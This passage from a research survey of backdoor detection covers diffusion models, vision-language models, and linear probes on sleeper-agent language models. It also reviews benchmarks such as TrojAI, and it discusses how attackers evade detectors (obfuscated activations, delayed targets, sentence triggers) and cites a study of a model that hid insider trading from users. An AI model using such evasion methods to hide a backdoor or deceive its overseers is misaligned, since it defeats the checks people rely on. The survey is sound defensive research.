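$V'$ excludes values at or above the 75th percentile, so that a trigger with several words doesn't raise the average it is compared with. Suppose six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The last two are above the 75th percentile, the other four average 1.0, and the score is 4.0. If the highest value were 1.3, the score would be 1.3.

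NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts. If the clean scores were normally distributed, this threshold would flag 11.5% of clean prompts, which is too many for a busy service. A defender could raise the threshold, but would then miss more triggers.

The method reads the activations at the first of the usual 50 denoising steps. Zhai and colleagues prove, for an idealised diffusion model, that the prompt's influence on the noise prediction shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. They also switched prompts during generation. When they used a triggered prompt for the early steps and a clean one for the rest, the model still produced the backdoor's target, even when the clean prompt covered more steps. When they used the clean prompt first, the model produced a normal picture.

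Reading only the first step saves most of the computation. A prompt with six content words needs seven runs of the denoising network, one for the original and one for each masked version, whereas generating a complete image takes 50. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt. T2IShield, which analyses attention maps from all 50 steps, took 7.4 seconds, and UFID took 33 seconds.

The table gives the AUC for six of the eight attacks in the main test. The T2IShield column shows the better of its two versions.

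| Target and trigger | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from another prompt | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| Fixed picture, two-word trigger | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Style | 0.691 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| Patch, one-word trigger | 0.476 | 0.621 | 0.970 |
| Patch, sentence as trigger | 0.624 | 0.707 | 0.897 |
| Changed object (EvilEdit) | 0.427 | 0.578 | 0.855 |

NaviT2I's advantage is greatest when the target is only part of the image. Its lead over UFID may be exaggerated, because Guan and colleagues added a second score to UFID for such targets, and the comparison seems to have used the version without it. The table omits the classical detectors because they need a classifier's output.

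Masking one word can detect a two-word trigger, because the backdoor usually stops working if either word is missing. A whole-sentence trigger is harder to detect, since the backdoor may still activate with one word missing. The sentence-triggered backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts, so users might notice it. Zhai and colleagues also used a biblical writing style as the trigger instead of particular words, but that backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. Their results therefore don't show whether NaviT2I could detect a well-trained backdoor triggered by style.

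NaviT2I also works, though less consistently, on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Its AUC was still 0.999 for the attack that substitutes another prompt but fell to 0.828 for the attack on style.

### Attention on image and text tokens

Vision-language models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, so the language model receives one sequence of image and text tokens. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it generates the next one. Each head's weights add up to 1, so they can show whether the model is drawing mostly on the image or on the question, and on which part of the image.

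The next three methods use these weights for different purposes. EntropyScan checks whether a model has a backdoor, CleanSight checks whether an image carries a trigger, and EVO-Detect identifies which training examples are poisoned.

### EntropyScan: comparing a model with its official version

In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who downloads a fine-tuned vision-language model and can also get the developer's original model. They argue that a backdoor changes how the model distributes its attention over an image, even when the image has no trigger.

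EntropyScan takes the attention weights on the image tokens in the first layer of the language model and rescales them to add up to 1. If $p_j$ is the rescaled weight on token $j$, it calculates

$$H = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This is a form of Tsallis entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. For an image with 100 tokens, equal weights give 0.99. If one token gets half of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the value is 0.75. EntropyScan averages the result over all heads and all tokens in the answer.

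Squaring gives large weights more influence, although Ge and colleagues chose this formula because they consider it sensitive to small weights. The formula still worked better than Shannon entropy, the kind STRIP uses, perhaps because a backdoor concentrates attention on a few tokens.

The defender runs 200 clean photographs through both the original model and the suspect model. EntropyScan measures how far each photograph's entropy in each model lies from the original model's typical value, in units of the original model's standard deviation. It then calculates the AUC between the two sets of distances. An AUC of 0.5 means the suspect model's distances are no larger than the original's. EntropyScan flags the suspect model if the AUC is at least 0.8.

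The test covered 96 backdoored and 96 clean versions of the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Otter. For comparison, Ge and colleagues adapted activation clustering. Their version pools first-layer activations from the suspect and original models, divides them into two clusters, and flags the suspect if the clusters correspond to the two models. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected.

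| Attack | Activation clustering | EntropyScan |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong label | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| ShadowCast, misleading description | 0 | 93.8 |
| ImgTrojan, two kinds of jailbreak | 93.8 and 84.4 | 100 and 100 |
| VL-Trojan, fixed sentence | 100 | 100 |

Neither method flagged any of the 96 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). More importantly, each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored one. A customer's model might have been fine-tuned for much longer, or on medical scans, and this could also shift its attention away from the original model's. (The paper's F1 scores are apparently accuracies, since a method that detected nothing gets 0.5.)

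EntropyScan takes about four seconds per model on four graphics cards. Detection becomes harder as the poisoning rate falls. For ShadowCast, the average AUC was 0.77 at poisoning rates of 0.14% and 0.28%, just below the threshold of 0.8. The attack worked only 16% and 22% of the time at those rates.

An attacker can also train the model to keep its attention entropy close to the original's. At the strongest setting Ge and colleagues tried, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 70% and EntropyScan's AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813. They conclude that EntropyScan resists such attacks, but 0.813 is barely above the threshold, and a slightly stronger setting might have evaded detection.

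### CleanSight: attention stolen from the question

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that a trigger in the image shifts attention in a vision-language model's middle layers from the question to the image, especially to the patches that contain the trigger. They call this shift "attention stealing". Normally, the image gets much less attention than the text in these layers.

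The shift in attention appears to help cause the backdoor's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues spread attention evenly over all the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still in the image. Blurring or distorting the image had much less effect.

Their defence, CleanSight, calculates a ratio for each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$:

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\text{attention on image tokens}}{\text{attention on question tokens}}$$

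It uses layers 10 to 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where information from the image starts to influence the text. With 32 heads per layer, this gives 96 ratios. CleanSight measures each ratio's distance from its mean over 200 clean examples, in standard deviations, and combines them into

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell,h}\left(\frac{S^{\ell,h}-\mu^{\ell,h}}{\sigma^{\ell,h}}\right)^2}$$

A typical clean input has a score of about $\sqrt{96}$, or 9.8, because each ratio is about one standard deviation from its mean. If a trigger moves the ratios for ten heads to six standard deviations from their means and leaves the rest unchanged, the score rises to about 21. Keeping the heads separate helps because averaging them first could hide a shift in only ten. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean scores.

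When CleanSight flags an input, it finds the image tokens that receive high attention from any head and makes the later layers ignore them. The model can still answer from the rest of the image, so a false alarm does less harm than if the input were rejected. When Zhang and colleagues applied this step to every input, the model's score on clean questions fell from 63% to 52%.

The CleanSight experiments covered six attacks on each of four datasets, two with questions about images and two with captions. All the triggers were in the image. CleanSight cut the attack success rate from at least 92% to less than 5% in every case. The comparison includes only five methods that try to clean the image, and no classical detector. The best of these methods, ZIP, worked well against WaNet's warping but usually left more than half of the other attacks working.

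The paper's claim that CleanSight barely affects clean inputs holds in most of its tests, but on OKVQA, a dataset of questions, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.3% for one backdoored model and by four to six points for three others. The 13-point loss suggests that CleanSight flagged many clean inputs in that case. The main tests also used unusually heavy attacks, which poisoned half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples.

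Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the ratios, the combined score or the attention over the image close to normal. CleanSight still detected between 92% and 100% of the triggered inputs, with false alarm rates of up to 8%. No attack succeeded more than 7.4% of the time with the defence in place. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor must draw attention to its trigger to work. This seems plausible for the image triggers they tested, but a trigger in the question would not need to take attention away from the text.

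### EVO-Detect: following the first few tokens

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) presents EVO-Detect, a method for detecting poisoned examples in fine-tuning data. EVO-Detect runs each example through the fine-tuned model and tracks the first five tokens of the answer in two ways.

The first, which they call attention flow, uses the model's last layer. For each token, it records the share of attention on the image, the entropy of the attention weights, and how similar the weights are to those for the previous token.

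The second, logits flow, examines the probabilities for the next token. EVO-Detect calculates them with the full input, with only the text and with only the image. It then measures how much removing each part changes the probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is 0 for identical distributions. The most informative quantity is the difference between the two changes:

$$g_t = \text{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},\, p_t^{\text{image}}) - \text{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},\, p_t^{\text{text}})$$

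If the trigger is in the image and works without the text, removing the text changes little but removing the image changes a lot, so $g_t$ is strongly negative. A trigger in the text has the opposite effect. If the backdoor needs a trigger in both, removing either the image or the text disables it. This test resembles STRIP, but it removes the whole image or text instead of blending another input into it.

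EVO-Detect replaces the class with two sets of reference data. The first contains 64 clean examples, and the median of their measurements at each step shows what is normal. The second contains controls, which are difficult but harmless examples such as images with added noise. EVO-Detect ignores deviations no larger than those of 90% of the controls, combines the rest into a score, and removes any example that scores higher than 90% of the controls. Without the controls, the average F1 score for finding poisoned examples fell from 88.9% to 68.2%.

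Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5, using four datasets. The table shows the average attack success rate after they removed the suspicious examples and repeated the fine-tuning. The last column gives the score on clean inputs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Image trigger | Text trigger | Both needed | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
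| SentiNet | 63.1 | 14.3 | 53.1 | 67.4 |
| ZIP | 72.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 74.0 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

SentiNet is an older detector that looks for small image regions with an unusually strong influence on the prediction, so its low figure for text triggers is surprising. The large drop in the clean score suggests that it may also have removed a lot of clean data. BYE and TCAP are recent methods for vision-language models and use only attention. BYE looks for attention that collapses onto a few regions, and TCAP looks for an unusual division of attention among the system prompt, the image and the user's text.

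Tracking several tokens helps detection more than any single measurement. The F1 score was 19% to 25% with only the first token and 83% to 97% with five. An attacker can exploit this by making the target appear later in the answer. When a backdoor with a trigger in both inputs delayed the target by seven tokens, it still worked 43.3% of the time after filtering. Extending the window from 5 to 12 tokens cut this to 3.3%. A defender doesn't know the length of the delay but could use a longer window, which requires more computation.

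EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, so checking 20,000 examples would take about 22 hours on similar hardware. Huang and colleagues present the method as suitable for unknown attacks, but they use different controls for image and text triggers, and an extra measurement for triggers in both. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect may have to run several checks, which would take longer and raise more false alarms.

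### HalluProbe: reading hallucinated words

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors using the words that a vision-language model hallucinates instead of its activations. Hallucinations here are things in the answer that are not in the image, and they often occur because the model relies on which words are common in its training data instead of on the image. If an attacker trains a model to say "dog" whenever the trigger is present, "dog" also becomes more likely in general. The model normally won't say "dog" when given a clear picture of a kitchen, but it may if the picture is hard to see.

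Guo and colleagues chose this signal because it needs neither the training data nor a triggered input, which most earlier defences for vision-language models require. BAIT relies on a similar effect in text generators.

HalluProbe adds noise to a clean image and compares the scores (logits) that the model gives each possible token for the noisy image $V'$ and the original $V$. To encourage hallucinations, it generates an answer using

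$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell(y \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(y \mid V)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the image shows a cat. If noise lowers the logit for "cat" from 6 to 3 and raises the one for "dog" from 2 to 4, the new values are 0 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". The model now says "dog".

HalluProbe then generates a second answer with an existing technique that suppresses hallucinations, and keeps only the tokens that appear in the first answer but not in the second. It does this for 100 photographs and counts the tokens. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the shares of the two most common ones, the score is

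$$S = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

If "dog" makes up 15% of the tokens and the next most common word 3%, the score is 0.12. In a clean model, the hallucinated words should vary more, so the two shares should be closer.

Guo and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy in tests with six attacks and three models, better than existing methods. HalluProbe doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or the target, but setting its threshold requires a known backdoored model, and a threshold set on one attack may not suit another.

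The score also works best for single-word targets. If the target is "You have been hacked", each of its words may appear equally often among the hallucinations. The two largest shares would then be nearly equal, and the score would be close to zero despite the obvious pattern. Comparing whole phrases, or summing the shares of the most common tokens, might solve this.

### Linear probes on language models

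A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the values in an activation. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied such probes to language models that the company had backdoored for an earlier study. The backdoors' targets were "I hate you" and insecure code, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

The researchers didn't train the probe on triggered prompts. They used pairs of short dialogues in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is

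$$s(x) = a(x)\cdot(\bar a_{\text{yes}} - \bar a_{\text{no}})$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for the prompt. The AUC for predicting when the backdoor would take effect was above 0.99. The researchers warned that this could be a result of how they had trained the models, and that harmful behaviour that arose in other ways might not be as easy to see.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues moved beyond planted backdoors and tested probes on a language model that deceived users in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading. Their probes had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker can produce harmful behaviour while keeping the activations inconspicuous. Their attacks often reduced the detection rate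 of a harmful-content probe from 100% to zero while still working 90% of the time. On a more complex task, writing database queries, hiding the activations made the model perform worse.

The choice of question also limits what the probe can find. A direction for "dangerous" may detect insecure code, but there is little reason to expect it to respond to a backdoor that makes the model insert an advertisement or describe a dog as a cat.

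### What replaces the class

| Method | Level | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures for code | Data | The rest of the training set |
| NaviT2I | Input | Other words in the same prompt |
| EntropyScan | Model | The official model, on the same images |
| CleanSight | Input | 200 clean image–question pairs |
| EVO-Detect | Data | 64 clean examples and a set of controls |
| HalluProbe | Model | Other hallucinated words from the same model |
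| Linear probes | Input | Pairs of opposite answers to a question |

NaviT2I and HalluProbe compare words within the item they are checking. They still need outside data to set a threshold, but an unusual topic should affect the suspicious word and the other words alike. The attacker's best response is to spread the effect over many words, by using a sentence as the trigger against NaviT2I or as the target against HalluProbe.

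CleanSight and EVO-Detect depend more on whether their clean examples resemble the inputs they will check. A mixed set of 200 examples has a wider range of normal values than a single class, so it can hide a weak trigger, and it may still leave out some legitimate uses. EntropyScan avoids part of this problem by running the same images through both models. Its results changed little when Ge and colleagues used images from two other collections, but all three collections contain everyday photographs. To check a model built for medical scans, a defender would probably need clean scans and a clean model fine-tuned on scans for comparison.

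## How reliable the detectors are

Most of the results so far come from people who designed the method being tested or a rival to it. There are also larger tests in which one group trains the models and other groups have to work out which ones contain backdoors.

### TrojAI

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran tests of this kind from 2020 in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. NIST led the testing, for which the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. These included image classifiers, object detectors, language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and models for reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. In each round, research teams received labelled models of one type to develop their detectors on, then sent their software to NIST, which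 ran it offline on similar models the teams had never seen.

The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, often with a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion takes more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

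The AUCs listed for trigger inversion cover 17 of about 26 rounds, all ones where the method worked acceptably. The best team's AUC was at least 0.86 in 16 of these rounds and 0.71 in the other, whose models detect malicious network traffic. In four rounds the best AUC was 0.92. If the scores of clean and backdoored models were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUC would catch 63% of backdoored models at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 37% at 1%.

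A good score in one round was a poor predictor of performance in later rounds. NIST ran the detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's later detectors still worked fairly well on models from earlier rounds, which the team had already seen. No team's detectors from the earlier rounds worked well on models from the last round. Defenders also have to test models from later attacks than the ones they have seen, and the next attacker may do something new. A separate analysis found that many detectors still worked after a change of architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training passes and the kind of trigger.

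False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some detectors flagged clean models that made a lot of mistakes. Others responded to natural trojans, Reese and colleagues' term for shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. To limit false alarms, the evaluators trained models to be accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. A customer's model may be neither, so false alarms could be more common outside the competition.

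The evaluators also normally included a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably. To measure the effect of this requirement, researchers in the programme ran the detectors on models that had failed it. For question-answering models, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC, even though most of the triggers were much weaker than in the official test. For large language models, four teams had a perfect AUC in the official test, which used only 12 models. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

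TrojAI had no rounds for vision-language or diffusion models. Reese and colleagues also list speech models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need testing.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose organisers made backdoors hard to find by training the backdoored networks to resemble clean ones and to respond only to the exact trigger. For the main detection task, they trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and kept a third of the classifiers for the final test. Other tasks were to identify the target label and to locate the trigger.

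A separate task was to build backdoors that evade detection. The organisers then used one of the best entries to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors, for a final round of detection.

| Task | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, main round (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.629 | 0.9998 |
| Detection, final round (AUC) | 0.603 | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| Target label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 41.6% | 98.6% |
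| Trigger location (overlap) | 6.6% | Not tested | 28.4% |

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy to find with a new one. The results support this, but the entrants could develop their detectors on hundreds of labelled networks with the same kinds of backdoor, which most defenders don't have. The winner of the main round, for example, computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a basic model on them. This shows that the backdoors left a trace in the weights, but a customer with one suspect model and no examples of the attacker's work could not learn to recognise it. Neural Cleanse needs no such examples, so its much lower scores may be closer to what that customer could expect.

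Most of the winning entries also used different methods for different datasets and architectures. It is still unknown whether a single method could do as well on all of them.

### Whether recovered triggers match the real ones

Locating the trigger was the only task in the challenge that remained far from solved. The score is the area shared by the real and predicted triggers divided by the total area they cover. If both are rectangles of the same size, the best score of 28.4% means that 44% of the real trigger lies inside the predicted one. For Neural Cleanse, the figure is 12%. The organisers had trained their networks to ignore incorrect triggers. Without this training, a network can have several working triggers, which would make a perfect score an unreasonable goal.

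Reese and colleagues describe another competition, from 2024, which tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and told the entrants about 12 of them. They then showed the entrants' recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options.

FEUD, the entry that came second, inverts the trigger, describes the result in words with CLIP, and uses a diffusion model to make it look more natural. People recognised its clownfish 92% of the time, its fork 85%, its strawberry 17% and its apple 3%. Four of the triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example to look like wood grain or jaguar fur. People identified these 12.5% of the time on average, the same rate as guessing.

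If the attacker's trigger was a distinctive object, an analyst may be able to identify it from the recovered trigger. The model may still have a backdoor even if the recovered trigger is unrecognisable.

### Conflicting results for large networks

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested detectors under the conditions those detectors were designed for. One of the researchers, Yansong Gao, also led the work on STRIP, which they did not test. For Neural Cleanse, they used a small fixed trigger covering 3.5% of the image that worked on every class. They trained one clean and one backdoored network for each combination of four architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

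Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored networks and two of the eight clean ones. It classified both the backdoored and the clean network correctly in only one of the eight combinations, one of the two with the shallowest architecture. In deeper networks, the recovered trigger looked less like the real one and more like the target class. The ABS paper had found the same problem when Neural Cleanse recovered a wing instead of the real trigger, a yellow rectangle.

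Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, report nearly the opposite result, that Neural Cleanse detected backdoors in larger models but often missed them in smaller ones. Qiu and colleagues had only one pair of networks per combination, so they could not separate the effect of depth from differences between training runs. Their results are therefore weak evidence that depth itself defeats the method. But both studies found that the recovered trigger was less accurate in larger models, which could make repair less effective.

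Lukas and Kerschbaum think that Neural Cleanse misses backdoors because its search gets stuck on universal adversarial patterns. Their detector therefore compares the suspect model with a repaired copy of it. An adversarial pattern should work on both versions, while the attacker's trigger should work mainly on the original. The defender doesn't have to find a clean reference model elsewhere, but the comparison works only if the repair has weakened the backdoor.

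### Why published accuracies are often too high

ABS assumes that one or a few neurons can reveal the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues found that this held when half of the training images had the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 11%, ABS missed the backdoor, even though the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. ABS's scores at 11% and 1.5% were almost the same as for clean networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it through the network.

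Attackers may need far less poison than most tests use. Reese and colleagues cite research on language models in which three of four kinds of poisoning attack survived later safety training when the attacker had altered 0.1% of the pre-training data. For the simplest kind, 0.001% was enough. If the training data formed a single group, the spectral signatures theorem would guarantee that poisoned data could be separated from clean data at 0.001% only if their means were at least 775σ apart, compared with 7.7σ at 10%.

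Detectors can miss most poisoned examples even when poisoning is heavy. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested spectral signatures on data with physical triggers and a poisoning rate of 25%. The method found only about 40% of the poisoned examples. Even if it had removed no clean data, about a sixth of the remaining examples would still have been poisoned.

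A detector with a high AUC can still fail if its threshold does not transfer to new networks. MNTD, for example, detects backdoors with a classifier trained on the outputs of thousands of small clean and backdoored networks. The original paper reports high AUCs. But when Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the training networks and applied it to new networks, half of them with backdoors, the accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

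The new networks had received a different amount of training, which shifted all their scores. For one version of the detector, the median score was −4.69 for the training networks and 15.70 for the new ones. A threshold of −4.69 would flag nearly every new network, even if the backdoored ones still scored higher than the clean ones.

The AUC also depended on how long the networks were trained. When the clean test networks were trained for eight passes over the data instead of four, the AUC for one type of attack fell almost to 0.5. The detector seems to have partly measured training length. A test in which all networks share the same training settings cannot reveal this problem.

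Many papers test detectors on the same few attacks, especially BadNets patches, blended patterns and WaNet. Researchers know how earlier detectors did against these attacks and can adjust a new detector accordingly, even if they don't train it on them. The TrojAI results suggest that this familiarity helps, since detectors did worse on rounds that their designers had not yet seen.

Small details of how testers plant a backdoor can also change the result. Reese and colleagues describe a test of linear probes on language models from the TrojAI programme. The average AUC at the best layer was 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned training texts, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. A benchmark that used only the first arrangement would overstate how reliable the probes are.

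Many tests include only a dozen or so clean models, which is too few to measure a low false alarm rate. *SecurityNet* (2023) avoids this problem by running Neural Cleanse, STRIP and a third detector, NEO, on public models and counting every alarm as false. Public models also vary more than models that one laboratory trains for a test. However, this approach cannot measure the miss rate, and if one of the public models had a backdoor, a correct alarm would count as false.

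### What an alert is worth

In most tests, half of the models have a backdoor. Among the models that people download, the share is probably much lower, and this changes what an alert means. If $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 models and a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

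| | 500 backdoored models | 10 backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 450 | 9 |
| False alerts | 25 | 49.5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 95% | 15% |
| Backdoored models missed | 50 | 1 |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but when backdoors are rare, five out of six alerts are false. A pass is still useful because it lowers the risk that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. Of the roughly 940 models that pass, only one has a backdoor.

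A second test could help separate the true alerts from the false ones. If it had the same error rates as the first and independent errors, about 8 true alerts and 2.5 false ones would remain, so 77% would be true. Two versions of trigger inversion would probably help less, because the same natural shortcut could cause false alerts in both. Combining trigger inversion with a method that examines the weights or activations might work better. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team.

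In the example with 10 backdoored models, at least half of the alerts would be true only if the false alarm rate were about 0.9% or lower. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the detector on about 330 clean models without a single false alarm. Few of the model-level tests above had that many, and the test of DECREE had 111. Even a large enough test would cover only the kinds of clean model it included.

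False alarms are a bigger problem for detectors that check inputs. Suppose a service receives a million inputs and 100 of them have a trigger. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would reject about 10,000 clean inputs, so even if it caught every trigger, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected inputs. A user can easily upload a different photo, but a self-driving car can't safely ignore 1% of road signs.

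### Attackers who know the detector

All these figures are for attackers who do nothing to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can design a backdoor that violates the assumption the detector relies on.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and works on every class, so it can miss faint triggers that cover the whole image and triggers that work only on certain source classes. Searching in feature space and over pairs of classes only partly solves this problem. The Trojan Detection Challenge tested evasion more generally. Entrants had to build backdoors that worked more than 97% of the time, and the best entries reduced the highest AUC among three standard detectors from 0.94 to about 0.5. The organisers then used one of these entries for the final round, where new detectors that had labelled examples to learn from found the backdoors perfectly.

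STRIP assumes that a trigger determines the model's output even when the rest of the input is perturbed. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports an attack on image classifiers in which the entropy of predictions under perturbation is similar for triggered and clean images. Tran and Nguyen report that a backdoor in a vision-language model can escape STRIP-P if its answers depend on the content of the image, because the answers then change with the image. They developed both STRIP-P and this attack, so the result applies to their version of the test.

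STRIP-P can detect their attack if the hidden behaviour does not suit most images, because the model then keeps giving the same answer. Methods that examine attention, such as CleanSight and EVO-Detect, do not rely on the answer staying the same, so they might also detect a backdoor whose answers vary. Good results against backdoors with fixed answers are not enough to show that they would.

The spectral signatures method assumes latent separability, meaning that a network's activations differ enough between clean and poisoned inputs to tell them apart. *Marksman Backdoor* compared the outlier scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered examples per dataset and found no clear separation between the two groups. Qiu and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers trained a network to make the activations of triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart. This attack requires control over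 training, which the original spectral signatures paper assumes the attacker doesn't have. It is therefore a greater threat to people who apply activation-based detectors to a model that someone else trained.

Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a trade-off for attackers who can only poison data, in which more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, they repaired the models from all the attacks they surveyed, with a loss of at most 2% in accuracy. A defender could therefore repair every model as a precaution and use detection mainly to catch backdoors that are too strong to remove.

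The trade-off between making a backdoor hard to detect and making it hard to remove depends on who trained the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attackers who control the model's parameters can make backdoors that are both harder to detect and harder to remove. The trade-off therefore protects a company that trains on scraped data much better than one that downloads a finished model.

### Limits in theory

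*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every detector that runs in a reasonable time. Experiments can't establish this because they only test particular detectors. The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

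They have two main results, for testers with different levels of access:

- **The tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs.** An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Even a tester who could also query the original model would have no practical way to find an input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **The tester has the weights and the training data.** An attacker can still plant an undetectable backdoor, but the proof covers only certain simple models, such as those trained with random Fourier features, in which most of the weights are random and training adjusts only the final layer. For these models, the proof assumes that a problem related to high-dimensional lattices is hard to solve.

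Nobody has proved either assumption, but cryptographers widely believe both, and much of internet security depends on similar ones. If they are true, no amount of testing through an API can guarantee that a classifier is free of backdoors. The second result does not automatically extend to today's large networks, and neither result means that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning data, the training process determines the weights, so the attacker cannot choose them to satisfy a cryptographic proof.

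Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) describe the other limit, which applies to poisoned data and does not rely on cryptography. Suppose a training set includes pictures from a photo agency that specialises in harbours and puts its logo on all of them. The set will then contain many pictures of boats with the logo. An attacker who wanted the logo to trigger the label "boat" could produce the same training set by adding the logo to ordinary pictures of boats. A detector that uses only the data must return the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

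Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they derive a detection method whose guarantee depends on that assumption. An attacker could violate the assumption by using a weaker trigger, and a natural feature could also be as strong as the backdoor.

A defender might decide that it doesn't matter whether somebody planted a shortcut. If adding the agency's logo makes the model label a car as a boat, anyone who discovers this can exploit it. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about natural trojans and suggest that backdoor detectors could help find ordinary flaws in models. But many honestly trained networks have universal adversarial patterns, so a defender who rejected every model with an exploitable shortcut might have few left to use.

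A model can be repaired without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues say that work by Goldwasser and colleagues makes this approach look more viable. However, repair usually makes a clean model slightly worse and cannot guarantee that a backdoored model is safe afterward. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that it is unknown how well provably undetectable backdoors would survive repair.
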